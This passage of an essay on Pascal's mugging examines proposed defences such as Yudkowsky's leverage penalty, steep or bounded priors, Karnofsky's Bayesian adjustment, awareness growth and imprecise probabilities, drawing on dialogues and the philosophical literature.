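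Yudkowsky also asks whether any possible reality would match such a prior. He imagines that every computable universe exists, with a share of "magical reality fluid" that depends on the length of its program. He chose the silly name to remind himself that he was confused about the subject. Each universe divides its share equally among its parts, so each part of a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts gets only 1/(3↑↑↑3) of that share. The picture suggests that the two penalties are compatible, but it gives no evidence that our own world is like this.

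Commenters on the post complained that the result is a patch. One argued that utilities express what we want, while probabilities should reflect what the world is like, so badly behaved utility sums are no reason to change the probabilities. Hanson replied that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to think of scenarios that would cause problems for it. Yudkowsky had called the problem "semi-open" but changed this to "wide-open" after another comment.

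### Are you a random person?

Hanson's count gives the chance that a random person has enormous leverage, but you may know that you aren't a random person. One commenter describes a universe in which machines simulate any number of happy people, each with a label before their eyes marking them as simulated. You see no label, so if you live in that universe, you are one of the few people outside the machines and may be able to affect everyone inside them. The commenter thinks that such a universe is very unlikely, but that a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3 would be unreasonable.

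The penalty can be defended against this objection if you reason as though you had been picked at random from the universe's inhabitants. In a universe with X labelled people, you would then almost certainly have a label. Not having one lowers the odds of that universe by a factor of about X, which cancels the size of the stakes. Yudkowsky considers this reply but notes that it resembles the doomsday argument, according to which our being among the first 100 billion humans is evidence that there will never be vastly more.

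It also spoils the 226-bit calculation. Looking around a room can show that you are an Earthling and not one of your distant descendants, but not that you will have any, because the room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. A randomly picked person is about 10⁶⁹ times more likely to have a life like yours if humanity dies out soon than if it has a long future.

Counting causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, may help here, as Yudkowsky suggests. A galaxy contains about as many nodes whether or not anyone settles it, so a populated future doesn't make your place on Earth any rarer. A mugger who simulates 3↑↑↑3 people needs at least 3↑↑↑3 extra nodes, so his story still gets the full penalty.

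A rival rule, which one commenter attributes to Hanson himself, weights each universe by the number of people in it who have exactly your experiences. The labelled universe and an ordinary one might each contain one such person, in which case the missing label is no evidence against the labelled universe. The leverage penalty therefore depends on a disputed view about how to reason from your own existence.

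A related difficulty concerns bystanders who hear the mugger's offer but aren't asked for anything. They seem free to believe that he will save a googolplex of people if you pay. A commenter imagines some of them rushing to help, until others realise that anyone who interferes will gain leverage and make success less probable.

Another commenter thinks that you and the crowd should believe the same thing, using the example of a lottery on a gigantic planet. In a smaller version, a trillion people enter a lottery with one winner, and pranksters posing as lottery officials visit one person in a million. A million people therefore get a visit from a fake official, and one gets a visit from a real one. If an official comes to your door, you and your neighbours should all put the odds that he is a fake at about a million to one.

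Hanson's argument can largely accommodate this, because standing next to someone with leverage is nearly as unusual as having it. If each such person has at most 50 onlookers, a random person's chance of being an onlooker is at most 50 × 100/X, so onlookers should be almost as sceptical as you. But suppose that all X people whom the mugger promises to save are watching on a screen. If he is genuine, their position is common and yours is extremely rare. By Hanson's argument, it can then be reasonable for them to believe him but not for you, although you have all seen the same events.

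### Many days for one person

Bostrom's mugger promises all the extra days of life to Pascal, so there is only one beneficiary to count. Several commenters raised similar cases. In one, a madman threatens to make you immortal and tie you up in a self-repairing spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years. Another involves a creature that wants only paperclips, which don't make decisions and so can't be in anyone else's position.

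Yudkowsky answers that causal nodes cover these cases too. Every stretch of conscious life needs physical events, and a single decision that affects 10¹⁸ days of life is about as unusual as one person who affects 10¹⁸ others. When a commenter suggests one moment of unimaginably intense pleasure instead, he replies that it would take a correspondingly vast number of atoms or amount of computation. The commenter objects that atoms and computations aren't people, and that the post never precisely defines what the penalty counts. Yudkowsky's answer also assumes that magic needs more physical events to produce more happiness. If the Seventh Dimension could produce it without them, counting events wouldn't lower the probability.

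A different comment about the spaceship suggests a reason that doesn't involve counting anyone. A ship that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years must have a chance of failure of only about 1 in 3↑↑↑3 per year, and the commenter thinks the prior probability of such reliability is about that low too. This fits Pascal's case remarkably well. Suppose he gives a one in a billion chance to the days of bliss starting at all. Once they start, there is a fixed daily chance r that they stop for good, but he doesn't know what r is. If he spreads his probability over the possible values of r with density 1,000 × (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹, which makes r about one in a thousand on average, then the chance of x unbroken days is

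10⁻⁹ × 1,000 / (x + 1,000) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

This is the reciprocal function that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal proposed, so he could have defended it as ordinary uncertainty about how long good things last, without referring to the mugging.

The defence has two gaps. First, it ignores the days of bliss Pascal keeps if the bliss stops early. Once he counts these, his chance of getting at least x days is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), and the expected number of days grows like a millionth of the natural logarithm of x. It reaches one day when the mugger promises around 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁷ days, a number he can write in a few characters. Second, the density gives no probability to r being exactly zero. If Pascal allows even a 1% chance that the bliss, once started, can't fail, p(x) never drops below 10⁻¹¹, and a promise of 10¹¹ days is enough to get the wallet.

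## A fast-falling prior revised after each offer

Pascal could have kept his reciprocal function and applied it to the total payoff. Instead he tells the mugger that he can "re-imagine" his probabilities, which he couldn't do with the coin in St. Petersburg. Since the Boss raises the rewards exponentially, he will lower the odds exponentially. His new probability that the mugger will come through with x days, given that the mugger has also told him about the 2ˣ others, is

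p(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000))

He then repeats the sum over every promise the mugger might make, with the same promise distribution, 1/2ˣ. The number of muggers cancels the promise distribution, as it did before, but the terms that remain now have a finite sum. They are

n / (10⁶ × (2ⁿ + 1,000))

and they add up to about 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ utils. Pascal also divides by his doubts about the Boss's story. Hiller and Hasan are inconsistent here, because the discount was 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) when Pascal introduced it and is now 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The result should be 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ or 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴, and the 1 × 10⁻²⁵ that they print matches neither. Nothing turns on this, since even the undiscounted sum is far too small to justify handing over a wallet.

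### After the mugger names a figure

The mugger accepts that this works "formally" and moves on to a different complaint. He gives up too soon. Hiller and Hasan do not calculate what the offer is worth once he has named a figure, and the new function fails at that point. If 2ˣ muggers promise x days each, the offer is worth

2ˣ × x × p(x) = x × 2ˣ / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000))

which is very close to x/10⁶ for any large x. A promise of slightly more than a million days from each mugger is therefore worth more than the wallet. If Pascal divides by 10¹⁸, the mugger needs slightly more than 10²⁴ days, which takes him no longer to say.

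The sum came out small only because Pascal hardly expected to hear such a promise. His promise distribution gives a million days a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. With a less pessimistic distribution, such as q(x) proportional to 1/x², the terms would shrink only as fast as 1/x, and the sum would diverge.

Hiller and Hasan describe the third option as a probability that falls "exponentially faster" than the rewards grow. Pascal's new function falls much faster than x grows, but the total payoff R is x × 2ˣ days, and the probability falls more slowly than 1/R. The expected payoff, R × p(x), is about x/10⁶ days, which increases with x, so the function doesn't defeat the offer Pascal designed it for.

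A steeper function of x wouldn't protect Pascal either. Suppose that p(x) and q(x) are above zero for every x, and that the Boss brings more than 1 / (x × p(x) × q(x)) muggers for a promise of x days. Every term in Pascal's sum then exceeds 1, so the sum diverges. Once the mugger has named a figure, the Boss needs only 1 / (x × p(x)) muggers. For a promise of a single day, that is about a billion muggers, or 10²⁷ if Pascal applies the larger discount.

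A probability of at most c/R never needs revising, because it keeps the value of every offer at or below c. His exponential formula would also work if R replaced x. The best possible offer would then total 8 days and be worth about 6 × 10⁻⁹ utils.

### Choosing a prior for the decision it gives

The mugger complains that the new function is ad hoc. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what his function should look like, except that the sum should not diverge, and the mugger accuses him of rationalising his reluctance to pay. The mugger also reminds Pascal that he had seemed content with a different function. These are separate charges. If Pascal had proposed the exponential function at the outset just to avoid paying, he would have been guilty of choosing a prior to get the answer he wanted, but not of changing it midway.

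Pascal starts with the decision and looks for beliefs that support it, whereas on the usual view you work out what the world is like before deciding what to do. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected to the same reasoning in the leverage penalty.

Pascal's method goes wrong when the mugger asks for something of little value. Under Pascal's reciprocal function, a very large promise from a lone mugger is worth about a millionth of a util. Suppose the mugger asks for a pin worth a ten-millionth of a util to Pascal. If Pascal divides all his probabilities by a hundred to keep the pin, he is treating the pin's low value as evidence that the mugger is lying.

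Pascal has a possible defence if probabilities are just a way of describing choices. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, you consider A more probable than B if you would rather have a prize depend on A than on B. Pascal can then learn something about his own probabilities from his refusal, and he isn't cheating when he picks a function that fits it. But Savage's theory requires all of his choices to fit together, including what he does about the pin. His refusal could also mean that he doesn't value happy days the way he told the mugger he did.

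Pascal could also defend his prior by comparing it with Ockham's razor. Say a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, you should still give heads a probability of one half on the last toss. To learn anything from the first 99, you have to start by favouring some sequences, such as those that follow a simple rule. The past success of simple rules can't justify this preference, because it is a reason to trust them tomorrow only if you already have the preference. Perhaps its best defence is that nobody could learn from experience without something like it. Pascal could similarly say that he can't compare his options without a prior that penalises enormous rewards.

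This is a reasonable argument for having some penalty, but it doesn't determine which one. With c/R, Pascal's expected gain is finite whether c is a millionth or 2, and with a c of 2 he could end up paying. The razor has a similar problem. Usefulness alone doesn't rule out giving a large bonus to one complicated rule, because someone who does this but otherwise favours simple rules can still learn about almost everything.

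One defence of such a dogmatic prior is that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Pascal could cap his utilities or stop maximising expected utility, but either way he would give up something he believes in. With a steep prior he keeps both commitments and most of his ordinary decisions. For example, a voter may have about a 1 in N chance of deciding a close election whose result matters to N people. Although this is a long shot, polls and past elections support the odds, so a steep prior needn't stop anyone from voting. It mainly stops Pascal from acting on promises that no evidence supports. But if a claim is large enough, even good evidence may not convince him.

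### Priors that reach zero

The most dogmatic version assigns zero probability to every payoff above some limit K. Suppose Pascal's probability is 10⁻¹⁶ for any total payoff up to K days and zero beyond that. The best offer is then K days, with an expected value of K × 10⁻¹⁶ utils, so he keeps his wallet as long as K is below 10¹⁶.

Nothing Pascal knows about the world favours a limit of 10¹⁵ days over one of 10¹⁷. Yet the best offer is worth a tenth of a util with the first limit and 10 utils with the second. If he picks the first for that reason, he is again basing his beliefs on the price of the wallet. Two people who chose different limits would have no obvious way to settle their disagreement.

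Pascal could instead rule out certain kinds of story, such as those that involve extra dimensions or enormous coincidences. This looks less arbitrary, but he might rule out the truth. Some current theories in physics imply that our descendants could create infinitely many happy lives, and Pascal would have to be certain that all of them are false to avoid every problem with huge payoffs.

A probability of zero is also permanent under Bayes' rule, because updating multiplies the prior, and zero times any number is zero. If Pascal sets K at 10,000 and the mugger then delivers 10,000 days of bliss as promised, Pascal would still have to be certain that the mugger wouldn't provide another.

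### A prior from life experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a prior meant for comparing charities rather than for answering muggers. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argues that donors should not rank charities by rough estimates of how much good they do. One of his models is a website that rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

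The forum post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* describes Karnofsky's method as treating an estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value. For the mugger, he supposes that life has taught you how much your actions usually achieve. Your prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody now estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. To combine the two, you weight each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

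(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so beyond a modest size, a bigger promise is worth less. Karnofsky finds this intuitive. He thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, because the smaller threat is more plausible.

He also objects to multiplying an estimate by 1% or 10% to be safe when it looks too good. The right adjustment depends on how extravagant the claim is, so a fixed percentage can leave the estimate far too high. Pascal's division by 1,000 quadrillion is also a fixed adjustment.

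Life experience may not be enough to justify Karnofsky's prior. A bell curve gives an action about a 4 in 10³⁵⁰ chance of being worth more than 40 standard deviations above the mean, which is too small a probability to check against a lifetime of experience. If you remember the results of 100,000 actions and none was spectacular, you can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 actions have spectacular results, but the rate could still be one in a billion. As with the speed prior, giving even a little weight to a more permissive prior could also remove the protection.

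Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates, but that the right distribution for the mugger's case is not log-normal (one in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). Karnofsky had written that his analysis also covers log-normal distributions if one takes logarithms first, but doing so makes a large difference here. Suppose a typical action is worth 1, and the prior and the error are equally wide on the logarithmic scale. The adjustment then halves the logarithm of X, so the adjusted value grows in proportion to √X, and the mugger can offset the adjustment by squaring his promise.

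Karnofsky's method seems better suited to charities than to muggers. Russell distinguishes muggers who promise whatever it takes to exploit someone from donors who are honestly trying to estimate how much good a speculative project could do. The donors' mistakes may well behave like noise in a measurement. A mugger picks a number large enough to outweigh your doubts, without measuring anything.

Karnofsky, however, trusts his intuitions more than the framework, and expects he would keep most of his objections even if the framework turned out to be flawed. He thinks his brain draws on far more experience than he could write down, so a prior based only on what he can name and justify may be less accurate than his gut feeling. If he is right, Pascal's sense that every offer is a bad one is evidence that Pascal's first function assigned the offers too high a probability, and acting on that sense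 is not simply rationalisation.

This defence has limits. Karnofsky admits that trusting your gut can be an excuse for believing what you want. Pascal also has much more experience of strangers who make promises than of events with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. His intuition may be good evidence that he shouldn't pay, but it is little evidence about whether to put x in the exponent of his prior.

### Changing the function midway

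The standard rule for learning is to update by Bayes' theorem, as in the earlier example of the 200-day and 50,000-day promises. Philosophers call this conditionalisation. It changes your probabilities but not the prior you started with. The statistician Stephen Senn, quoted in *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior* (2017), thinks you had the wrong prior if any possible set of results could make you want to change it.

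Strictly speaking, Pascal's two functions are consistent, since the first gives the probability of delivery given a promise of x days, and the second gives it given the same promise plus a story about a Boss. Someone could hold both from the start and treat the story as evidence against the mugger. For a promise of 20 days, the story would have to lower the probability by a factor of about 1,000, from one in a billion to one in a trillion, which is believable. For 100 days, the factor is about 10²⁷, so people who would keep such a promise would have to be that many times less likely than muggers in general to mention a Boss. This is very hard to believe, especially since the mugger could deliver his own 100 days even if the Boss had invented all the others.

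In any case, Pascal had no opinion about the Boss beforehand. Suppose, then, that he simply replaced his prior. A well-known betting argument is meant to show why this is irrational. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. To illustrate the argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent who gives S and T a probability of 1/5 each and gives both together 1/10. Her probability for S given T is therefore 1/2. Let's say that she plans to move to 1/4 instead if she learns T. You can then sell her two tickets at prices she considers fair:

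- For 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, with a full refund if T is false.
- For 5 cents, a ticket that pays 25 cents if T is true.

If T is false, she gets her refund on the first ticket and loses 5 cents on the second. If T is true, she makes 20 cents on the second ticket, but she now values the first at only 25 cents and will sell it back to you at that price. She is 5 cents worse off either way.

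According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, this argument works only against someone who follows a rule fixed in advance. If you learn T and then pick a new probability function without such a rule, nobody could have known beforehand which tickets to sell you. Pascal had no plan to switch functions, so the argument doesn't apply to his first switch.

It does count against the third option, which involves more than one switch. Pascal would keep changing his function in response to whatever the mugger or the Boss says next, and the mugger knows this. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew uses bets to argue that, under a plan of this sort, your present probabilities must be a weighted average of the probabilities the plan might lead you to adopt. Suppose Pascal is sure that another boast is coming and plans to lower his probability for a given promise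 whatever the boast turns out to be. His present probability is then higher than every value it might move to, so it can't be an average of them, and he should lower it now.

### A possibility Pascal had not considered

Pascal's best excuse is that the Boss took him by surprise. He says he wouldn't have agreed to the first function if he had known about her. The mugger replies that nothing about her breaks the terms of their deal, and that Pascal could not have known what else would come along.

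Conditionalisation doesn't cover surprises like this. Under that rule, your new probability is your old probability given the new information, but you don't have one if the possibility had never occurred to you. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists learning about new theories and correcting errors among the common complaints against the rule. Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth".

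*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, uses a trip to the cinema to explain how awareness can grow. You know that tonight's film is in French or German, and that it is a thriller or a comedy. You might then realise that it could also be a drama, which adds a possibility to your list. Or you might realise that the language could be easy or difficult to follow, which divides the possibilities you already had.

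In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø propose that in both cases the ratios between your old probabilities should stay the same when you become aware of new possibilities. If you thought German twice as likely as French, you should still think so after remembering that dramas exist.

Pascal can follow the rule and still choose any probability he likes for a mugger with a Boss. His old possibilities were that a lone mugger delivers and that a lone mugger doesn't. He can leave the ratio between these two unchanged, and the rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. Pascal also introduces his second function as applying "in the context of" the mugger's claim about the others. On this reading, he has added to his first function rather than replaced it.

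The mugger could object that the first function was supposed to cover any promise of x days, whoever else was involved. But the rule itself is doubtful. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair rather than just a warm friendship. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship, although you were already aware of both possibilities. Hearing about the Boss could likewise make Pascal more suspicious of lone muggers.

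In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples by splitting awareness growth into two stages, in which you first revise your picture of the possibilities and then extend your beliefs to cover them. Pettigrew is less hopeful about finding a strict rule. You can't consciously plan for a possibility you haven't thought of, because making the plan would already require being aware of it. He also shows that his own averaging requirement rules out little. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You could plan to raise the right to 7/12 if you discover a distinction within the left, and to raise the left to 7/12 if you discover one within the right. Neither change has an obvious justification, but the requirement permits both because they average out.

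Pascal can therefore claim a lot of freedom to revise his prior the first time the Boss surprises him, but he can't claim as much for every later boast. In the abstract of a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality puts "surprisingly strict constraints" on how you can expect to respond to anticipated awareness growth. After the Boss's first appearance, Pascal may not know what her next offer will be, but he knows it will probably involve a larger reward.

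### Correcting a mistake

Another reason to change a prior is that you made an error when you chose it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a theorem that follows from axioms you accept, though you haven't noticed. You give it a probability of 50%. Somebody then shows you an intermediate result that makes the connection obvious, and you give the theorem and the intermediate result together a probability of 90%. Two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone, so you have to raise the theorem to at least 90%. You have learned what your own assumptions imply without observing anything new about the world, and anyone with limited computing power will sometimes have to revise a prior this way.

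Yudkowsky would react in a similar way if the mugger tore a hole in the sky. Suppose he had given a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence that favoured it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Conditionalisation would raise its probability to about 10⁻⁹⁰. He would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether the prior had been a mistake, because people with well-calibrated priors should almost never see such strong evidence for a claim they considered so improbable. He calls the resulting change a "super-update".

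The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue tries to exploit this. He points out that Yudkowsky would take him seriously if the sky opened, and that, by Yudkowsky's own limit, no evidence could favour his story by more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1. The mugger concludes that Yudkowsky must already give the story a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10²⁶), which is easily enough to justify paying when 3↑↑↑3 lives are on offer. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

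Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent, and the incoherence is serious. Your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that the sky will open, and you know that you would then give the mugger a 1% chance of telling the truth. Your present probability should be at least 10⁻¹¹. If you would react the same way however many lives the mugger promised to save, your probability should never fall below that, however large the promise. Yudkowsky can keep his tiny prior only if he doesn't let his expected change of mind affect what he believes now.

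Pascal has seen nothing like a hole in the sky. A few more people have walked up to him in the alley, and he has noticed something about his own function, so his situation is closer to the theorem example. With one mugger, the promise and the total payoff were the same number, but the Boss separated them. When she turns a promise of 20 into a total of about 21 million days, the first function already assigns that total a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but Pascal mistakenly used the probability for 20.

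Steele and Stefánsson discuss a case on the same borderline. In the cinema example, you believe that the owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Once it occurs to you that films differ in how difficult their language is, you conclude that tonight's film is probably a thriller. A critic might say that you should have worked this out already. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed, but that the new idea supplied a necessary link. For Pascal, hearing about the Boss supplies that link. It expands his awareness and lets him see an error he had already made.

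Applying the reciprocal function to the total payoff wouldn't be ad hoc, because Pascal's original reason for the function also supports this change. He would have accepted it before he met the Boss if anyone had pointed out the difference between the promise and the total payoff. Instead, he keeps a function that depends on the promise alone and fits it to the 2ˣ muggers she happened to bring. If she comes back with 3ˣ muggers, he will have to change it again, and he will no longer be able to say that she took him by surprise.

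## Refusing to give a probability

By this point in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal says that perhaps he should have refused to give the mugger a function, just as he refused to answer the mugger's first question. The mugger calls this ad hoc too, because a probability distribution is only an assessment of how likely various states of affairs are, and Pascal shouldn't avoid making one because he is worried about what people in the street might later promise him. When the mugger asks what else he would refuse to give probabilities for, and why, Pascal has no answer.

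The charge is therefore that Pascal has no independent reason to refuse and no principled place to stop refusing. Whether this is right depends on what he refuses to do. When he declined to answer the first question, he only refused to name odds before hearing the promise, which seems prudent given Baumann's games. He could still have a probability p(x) for every x, just as a bookmaker who won't quote odds on "whichever horse you name" will still quote them on each horse. This refusal therefore has an ordinary motive and doesn't commit him to refusing other probabilities.

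Pascal could also refuse to narrow his answer to one number, as he briefly does when the mugger says a range will do. Or he could refuse to give even a range. Only this last refusal fits the fourth option as he describes it, and it is the hardest to defend.

### Why a range might be reasonable

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines that a stranger approaches you on the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You are asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste, but you have no statistics about such people and no theory of what they carry. Elga grants that a range such as 10% to 80% is a natural answer, though he goes on to argue against ranges. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On Joyce's view, even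 someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54% given the same evidence.

This reason for giving a range doesn't depend on wanting to keep one's wallet. Isaac Levi was already defending indeterminate probabilities in 1974, decades before the mugging. The reason also applies to the mugger at least as well as to the man with the jellyfish. Pascal knows something about strangers who ask for money, but he can't tell from anything he has seen whether a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is a hundred times less credible than a promise of 10¹⁶, or just as credible. If he gives a range for this reason, the first half of the mugger's charge fails.

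### Choosing with a range

Suppose Pascal's range runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days for a wallet worth 1 util. The expected gain from paying is −1 util at the bottom of the range and, as in Bostrom's dialogue, 99 utils at the top.

Keeping the wallet has the higher expected utility at probabilities below 10⁻¹⁸, and handing it over does at probabilities above 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal's range includes both, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing in that case, so he needs another one. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, sets out the main candidates. A worst-case chooser compares options by their lowest expected utility and a best-case chooser by their highest. A more permissive rule, called maximality, forbids an option only if some particular alternative has higher expected utility at every probability in the range. Elga also considers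 a midpoint rule, under which Pascal would act as if his probability were 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and expect to gain 49 utils.

| Rule | Promise of 10¹⁸ days, range from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ | Threat to take away 10¹⁸ days, same range | Promise of 10²¹ days, range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | refuse | pay | pay |
| Best case | pay | refuse | pay |
| Maximality | either | either | pay |
| Midpoint | pay | pay | pay |

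Only the worst-case rule requires Pascal to turn down the promise, but it requires him to pay if the mugger makes a threat instead, as he did in Yudkowsky's original story. Suppose paying would certainly keep Pascal safe. Paying then has a utility of exactly −1, while keeping the wallet has an expected utility between −100 and 0. The worst case for keeping it is −100, so Pascal must pay under this rule. Maximality lets him either keep his wallet or give it away in both cases.

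In the last column, the range starts above zero, so a promise of 10²¹ days has an expected gain of between 9 and 99,999 utils. The whole committee therefore votes to pay, and paying is the right choice under every rule. The lower end of the range acts as a floor, which is why Hiller and Hasan's mugger insisted that it be above zero.

### The bottom of the range

A range that includes zero may seem dogmatic. The issue first came up in discussions of Pascal's Wager. According to Hájek and Jackson, Hájek argued in 2000 that the Wager fails if your probability for God's existence can be a range that includes zero. Craig Duncan replied that anyone with such a range is a "dogmatic agnostic". Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, accepts that the Wager fails for this agnostic, but argues that no rational person has a range that includes zero for a contingent claim, one that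 could have been true or false.

The mugger's victim can leave zero out of the range, because the rewards are finite. If the range contains every number between 0 and 1/100 but not zero itself, then whatever reward the mugger promises, some numbers in the range are too small to make it worth the wallet. Every member of Pascal's committee can therefore respect regularity, although the committee as a whole has no lower bound above zero. The same range doesn't help in the Wager, since each of those numbers multiplied by infinity is infinity. Hájek and Jackson also mention ranges whose lower end is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive real number. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is always worth less than the wallet, but with an infinite reward the result depends on how large the infinity is.

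Another problem with a range that reaches down towards zero is that its lower end can stay there however much evidence you collect. Rinard (2013) illustrates this in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* with an urn in which either all the marbles are green or one tenth of them are. Your probability that they are all green ranges from 0 to 1. Each time you draw a green marble and put it back, the odds that they are all green rise tenfold. A starting probability of one in a billion becomes practical certainty after 20 draws. But the range always includes starting probabilities so low that they remain close to zero, so it still runs from 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles. Similarly, evidence that favoured the mugger by 10²⁰ to 1 would raise the top of Pascal's range from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 0.9999 but leave the bottom where it was, and he still wouldn't pay if he chose by the worst case.

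Pascal could avoid this by using a set of probability functions. Suppose that one gives every promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and the other is his reciprocal function. For a promise of 10¹⁸ days, the expected gain is 99 utils under the first and almost exactly −1 under the second, so the range is practically the same as before. The lower probability is now above zero for each promise, but it shrinks in proportion as the reward grows, so there is still no positive minimum across all promises. Evidence can also change it. If luck is the only alternative to magic, 20 correctly predicted coin tosses are enough to make a very large promise worth accepting under both functions.

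This arrangement also avoids a problem with single probabilities. Averaging the two functions would give Pascal a floor of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but a committee keeps the sceptic's function separate. However, the sceptic's function is the second option again, and the case for a range doesn't determine which other members to include. If Pascal adds a member whose probability halves with every extra day, persuading the whole committee to accept 10¹⁸ days would take about 10¹⁸ bits of evidence. Rinard points out that any exact endpoints for a range look arbitrary, much as there is no exact shade at which red turning to orange stops being clearly red.

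### Giving no probability at all

The historical Pascal wrote that reason cannot decide whether God exists. Hájek and Jackson consider whether this might justify assigning no probability to God's existence, as with a coin you know nothing about. The expected utility of wagering for God would then be undefined, and the Wager would fail because it requires wagering to have a higher expected utility than not wagering.

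The mugger's argument fails in the same way, but Pascal has no argument for keeping his wallet either. Hájek and Jackson note that the Wager also has a dominance argument, which doesn't need a probability because it relies on one option being at least as good as the other whatever the truth is. Neither Pascal nor the mugger has such an argument, because paying is worse if the mugger is lying and refusing is much worse if he isn't.

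It is also hard to believe that Pascal has no opinion. He surely thinks the mugger is less likely to deliver than a fair coin is to land heads ten times in a row, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,024. A run of about 53 heads would match his 10⁻¹⁶. He may also be sure that the mugger is more likely to deliver 10¹⁸ days than the coin is to land heads 1,000 times in a row, which gives a lower bound for that promise. To set one lower bound for all his possible promises, the mugger would need a single run of heads that is less likely than any of them, and Pascal can insist on longer runs for larger promises.

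Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, give a reason to state a range of probabilities rather than none. Their example is the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which wins alternate with losses, so that the expected payoff depends on the order in which you add up the terms. Any option with a positive probability of leading to this game also has an undefined expected utility. They recommend giving that probability as a range from zero to some positive number. This range lets you stay open-minded, because its upper end is positive, and still make decisions, because its lower end is zero. They argue that no single number could do both.

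Their argument would help de Blanc's agent, whose expected utilities are all infinite or undefined. It helps Pascal less when he faces a single finite promise, because his reciprocal function already gives every promise a positive probability, which he can use to decide what to do.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that perfectly rational people never have ranges, however poor their evidence is. Take some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose your range for it is 10% to 80%. You know that someone is about to offer you two bets, one immediately after the other:

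- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees you $5. Someone with a single probability p values Bet A at 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B at 25p − 10 dollars. She takes A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. Across your range of probabilities, A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality therefore lets you turn down each bet when it comes, so you could end up with nothing instead of the guaranteed $5. Elga finds it absurd to call this rational.

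He then considers other rules and rejects each one. The midpoint rule makes you take at least one bet, but it also makes you value bets on H as if its probability were exactly 45%. If your evidence is too unspecific to justify that probability, it is hard to see how it could justify those prices. Another rule narrows your range to 60–80% when you turn down A, so that you will accept B. By the same reasoning, choosing to wear a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain. A third rule is to plan to accept B whenever you turn down A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has already turned down A, so he sees no reason why the earlier bet should matter.

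Two years later, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the worst-case rule escapes his argument if the chooser looks ahead. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains why. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because a certain $5 is better than the worst case of holding A alone, and if you turn down A, you will also turn down B. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so you take A. But Elga notes that this rule can require you to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

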